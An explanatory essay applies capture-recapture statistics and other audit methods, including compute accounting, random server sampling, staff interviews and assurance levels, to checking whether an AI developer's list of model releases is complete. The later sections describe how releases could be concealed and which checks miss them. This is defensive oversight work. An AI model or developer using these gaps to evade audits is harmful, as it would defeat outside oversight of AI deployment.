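Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from two incomplete lists. Biologists developed it for wildlife. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later count how many fish in a second catch have marks. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to papers from 1896 and 1930. Epidemiologists now use it to count patients who appear on overlapping registers.

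For the invented developer, the registry can serve as the first catch and billing data as the second.

| | In billing | Not in billing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the registry | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not in the registry | 6 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 36 | unknown | unknown |

The registry contains 30 of the 36 billed releases, or 83%. If it also contains 83% of all releases, there must be 40 / 0.833 = 48 of them. In general, if the first list has n1 items, the second has n2, and m are on both, the estimated total is

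N = n1 × n2 / m.

The two records together show 46 releases, so the formula suggests that 2 more are in neither.

This formula is slightly biased when the numbers are small. A common correction, Chapman's version, is

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (41 × 37) / 31 − 1 ≈ 47.9.

Its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might move the estimate, is

√[(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)² (m + 2))] ≈ 1.7.

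The usual 95% range, about two standard errors either way, is 44.6 to 51.3. The lower end is impossible, since the auditor has already seen 46 releases. Doerfler and colleagues prefer a range based on a logit transformation, which avoids most of this problem and here gives about 46 to 57. Both ranges account only for chance, not for the possibility that the method's assumptions are wrong.

### What the formula assumes

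*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions for the two-list formula, two of which the auditor can control. One is correct matching. If the program fails to link 3 of the 30 shared releases, m falls to 27 and the estimate rises to 53. The other is a closed population, meaning that nothing enters or leaves it between the two counts. For releases, this mainly requires both extracts to cover the same period. If the billing extract stops in November, releases from December can't appear in both records.

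The third condition is that every release has the same chance of appearing in a given record. This is plainly false for a developer with internal models, which have almost no chance of appearing on a bill. Suppose the invented developer also made 10 internal releases that could enter neither record, because engineers loaded the models from files and nobody paid to use them. The true total is now 58, but the records still contain 40 releases in the registry, 36 in billing, and 30 in both, so the estimate stays at 48. Even the wider range ends just below 58.

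The French researchers planned for unequal chances by comparing the deaths in their two sources by age, sex, season and place, and making separate estimates where the sources differed significantly. An auditor could likewise separate customer releases from internal ones. But billing data would include no internal releases, so for those m would be zero and the formula would give no estimate, which is still less misleading than a combined estimate of 48.

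### When one record depends on another

The fourth condition is independence, meaning that a release's presence in one record must not change its chance of being in the other. If releases in the registry are more likely than others to appear in billing, the dependence is positive, and the overlap, m, is larger than it would be by chance. Because m is in the formula's denominator, this makes the estimate smaller.

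Positive dependence often arises because one list feeds another. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examines lists of problem drug users in England, where courts and police refer people to treatment. It compares such referrals to catching fish in a net, setting some aside, and counting them again in the second catch. These "precaptured" fish provide no information about how many are still in the water.

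A registry that notifies finance of each new model has the same effect. Suppose finance staff found only 15 of the invented developer's 30 shared releases on their own and learned of the other 15 from the registry. Without those notices, billing would have shown 21 releases, 15 of them also in the registry, and the estimate would have been 40 × 21 / 15 = 56 instead of 48. Jones and colleagues recommend recording referral sources or dates during matching so that analysts can remove likely precaptures. For releases, the auditor could ask who requested each billing identifier and when.

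Dependence also makes a list look more complete than it is. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of reporting in southern Belgium, warns that it may have overestimated completeness for this reason, because the microbiologists behind its second list also had a legal duty to report cases. At the invented developer, an inventory of 38 releases would be 79% complete if the total were 48, but only 66% if it were 58.

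Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies*, give a formula that makes the assumption explicit. Let φ be the chance that a release in the registry is also in billing, divided by the chance that a release outside the registry is in billing. If φ is 1, the records are independent. For the invented developer's figures, their formula simplifies to

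N = 40 + 8φ.

| φ | Estimated total | Releases in neither record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 46 | 0 |
| 1 | 48 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 6 |
| 2.25 | 58 | 12 |
| 4 | 72 | 26 |

Every row of the table fits the two records equally well, so no statistical test on those records can show which row is right. The auditor has to judge φ from how the systems work.

The estimate also depends on which lists the auditor compares. If the auditor used the inventory as one list and the combined records as the other, n1 would be 38, n2 would be 46 and m would be 38. The estimate would be 46, with no unseen releases. That result would be poor evidence of completeness, because staff probably also registered, billed or announced the releases they remembered to list.

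A high estimate is therefore more informative than a low one. If the formula had given an estimate of 60 releases when the auditor had seen only 46, and the matching was sound, the auditor would have had a strong reason to keep looking. An estimate close to the number already seen could mean that the records are nearly complete, or that they all miss the same releases.

### What a third list adds

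A third record may include more releases, and it allows a partial test of whether the first two are independent. Suppose a request log at another company contains 30 releases. The registry and billing both include 20 of them, 5 are only in the registry, 2 are only in billing, and 3 are in neither. Of the 25 releases in the registry, 80% are in billing, compared with 40% of the other 5. That suggests positive dependence, but with so few releases, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in ten.

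*Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* shows how much a third source can help. The researchers had three sources of breast cancer cases, and comparing them in pairs gave estimated totals of 766, 814 and 958. They used the third source to check the pair behind the highest estimate and found that the two were negatively dependent, which inflates an estimate. They then merged that pair into one list, compared it with the third source, and estimated a total of about 803 cases.

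A third list doesn't remove the need for an assumption, because the test covers only items on that list. An AI model missing from the request log may behave differently from those in it. Jones and colleagues had three lists with 192,551 drug users between them. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total number of drug users ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The standard rule for choosing a statistical model would have picked the one that gave 927,000, which experts considered infeasible. Adding a fourth list, of prisoners, raised the best-fitting model's estimate to 1.6 million.

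*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) concludes that analysts who can't justify an assumption about the unseen cases shouldn't produce an estimate. A less drastic option is to report a range. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and Plettinckx, 2020) shows that even weak knowledge of how lists depend on each other can narrow the range of possible totals. If an auditor had good reasons to put φ between 1 and 2 at the invented developer, the range would be 48 to 56, before allowing for chance. Those reasons would have been wrong if 10 releases had no way of entering either record.

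### Sampling servers at random

The independence of two sources is easiest to defend when the auditor creates it. Doerfler and colleagues pair an existing list with a random sample drawn without regard to that list. In their example, hospitals had reported breast cancer recurrences among patients in Atlanta, and reviewers then checked the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random. The random selection makes the two sources independent, even if the hospital reports are unrepresentative.

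An auditor can't draw a random sample of unknown releases, but can draw one of the machines that run them. Suppose the invented developer has 10,000 servers. The auditor picks 500 at random and records which model each is running. The chance of finding an unlisted model that runs on k servers is about

1 − 0.95^k,

or 64% for a model on 20 servers and 10% for a model on 2. Twelve monthly samples would raise the second figure to about 71% if the model ran all year. The sample finds widely used models more easily than small ones, so it doesn't give a direct estimate of the number of releases. It also needs a complete list of servers, which is easier to check than a list of releases because servers take up space, use electricity and cost money.

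### Deliberate concealment

Statistical estimates are of little use when someone is hiding a release. That person has a reason to keep it out of every record they can influence, so its absence from one record makes its absence from the others more likely, an extreme form of positive dependence.

A useful question is how many people and organisations would have to cooperate to keep a release out of every record. A manager who controls the inventory can omit a release from it without help. But the manager would need help from engineers, finance staff and perhaps hundreds of users to keep a widely used internal model out of the request logs, computing records and user interviews.

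Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of assurance AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ in what the auditor can see and what the auditor must take on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | Taken on trust | Ability to find hidden systems | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of several model versions through an API; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | None for undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
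| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of models; computing and governance records; interviews across several teams | That sampled areas are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Finds negligence, but not "shadow" systems or undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Finds most concealment, including major training runs if computing records are good enough | Several million dollars a year |
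| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Very little, mainly that nobody has an entirely new way to evade checks | Finds even fairly small hidden training runs and uses of models | Several million dollars a year |

Reconciling a developer's internal records requires roughly the access of AAL-2 and, like other work at that level, is better at finding carelessness than fraud. Even at AAL-3, the authors wouldn't expect someone who deeply distrusted the company to rely on the result when the stakes were very high. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out significant deception. It borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, but the authors offer no absolute guarantee even at that level. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

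The levels do not quite fit release inventories. The sample conclusion for AAL-3 covers "major" training runs and deployments, and rules out undisclosed runs above an agreed size. But a developer can release a model without training anything, by giving 400 more engineers access or by pointing an existing alias at a different model. An auditor making a claim about every release should therefore base the threshold on who gains access as well as on computing power.

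*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor who starts in January would need months to reach AAL-2, so the first reports probably can't rule out hidden releases.

### Evidence that is harder to hide

#### Computing records

Every model needs hardware to run on. In compute accounting, an auditor compares a developer's total computing capacity with its reported uses and investigates the difference. The invented developer's 10,000 servers provide 87.6 million server-hours a year. If its records of training, customer use, experiments, repairs and idle time add up to 84 million server-hours, the remaining 3.6 million, or about 4%, are unexplained.

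A secret training run on 2,000 servers for 60 days would use 2.9 million server-hours, which is most of that gap. A small internal model running on 2 servers would use only 17,520 server-hours in a year, so about 200 such models could fit in the gap. Compute accounting is therefore much better at finding large training runs than small releases.

It is also hard to do well. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about computing use largely on trust. Bills from cloud and electricity companies can help confirm the total, but they don't show which model a server was running. A large gap is still worth reporting, because it could mean that someone is misleading the auditor or that the company doesn't fully understand its own activities.

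A simpler figure may be enough to start an inquiry. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what share of the computing power they use to run models internally goes to sensitive work, such as AI research. If a developer reported 30% but the request logs for its listed models accounted for only 20%, the auditor could ask about the difference.

#### Staff interviews

Interviews can reveal a model that no system recorded. The auditor should speak to the people who use models as well as those who manage releases, and ask a factual question such as "Which models have you used this month?" If asked whether the list is complete, they would probably guess.

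Choosing interviewees at random stops management from steering the auditor towards well-prepared staff. If 400 of the invented developer's 2,000 employees use an unlisted model, 10 random interviews have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 employees use it, the chance is about 10%. A short, cheap survey could reach all staff, but people can lie in it as easily as in an interview, and a manager can tell a small team what to answer.

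#### Whistleblower channels

An employee who knows about a hidden release may be the only source for it. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for employees to report what they know and, at AAL-4, rewards for people who disclose unaccounted-for computing power. Rewards cost money and may attract false reports, which someone has to investigate.

Kwon and Casper found in January 2026 that California's SB 53 protected certain employees who report problems, but the version of New York's RAISE Act they reviewed had no such protection.

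Silence from staff is weak evidence that the inventory is complete. An engineer who uses an unlisted model every day has nothing to report unless they know that it isn't in the inventory. Letting employees search the inventory would fix this with very little effort. A row for a secret project could show only a code number that its own team would recognise.

### Developers' confidentiality concerns

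Developers have legitimate reasons to limit this access. Charnock and colleagues warn that computing records could reveal a company's research strategy, or tell competitors about a new training run long before launch. Rivals could also speed up their own internal research if they learned that a company had moved much of its computing power to such work. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summary figures, delaying some disclosures, and giving the details to regulators or to auditors under non-disclosure agreements.

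Another way to protect secrets is to use "clean teams", as companies planning a merger often do. Members of these teams can see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or dividing sensitive material among several auditors. Technical solutions are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets evaluators examine a model while both sides keep their information private, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

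Some developers already give outsiders access to sensitive systems. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Developers should find it easier to agree to a completeness test, because the auditor doesn't need the model itself or the method used to train it. For each model, the auditor needs only an identifier, the date of first use, the number and type of users, and evidence of the safety review.

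For a few projects, even the model's existence is secret, and a developer may refuse to show so much as a code number. Brundage and colleagues argue that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. At the invented developer, the auditor would state the refusal in the report and withhold any conclusion about "every release", even if all 46 known releases were on the corrected list.
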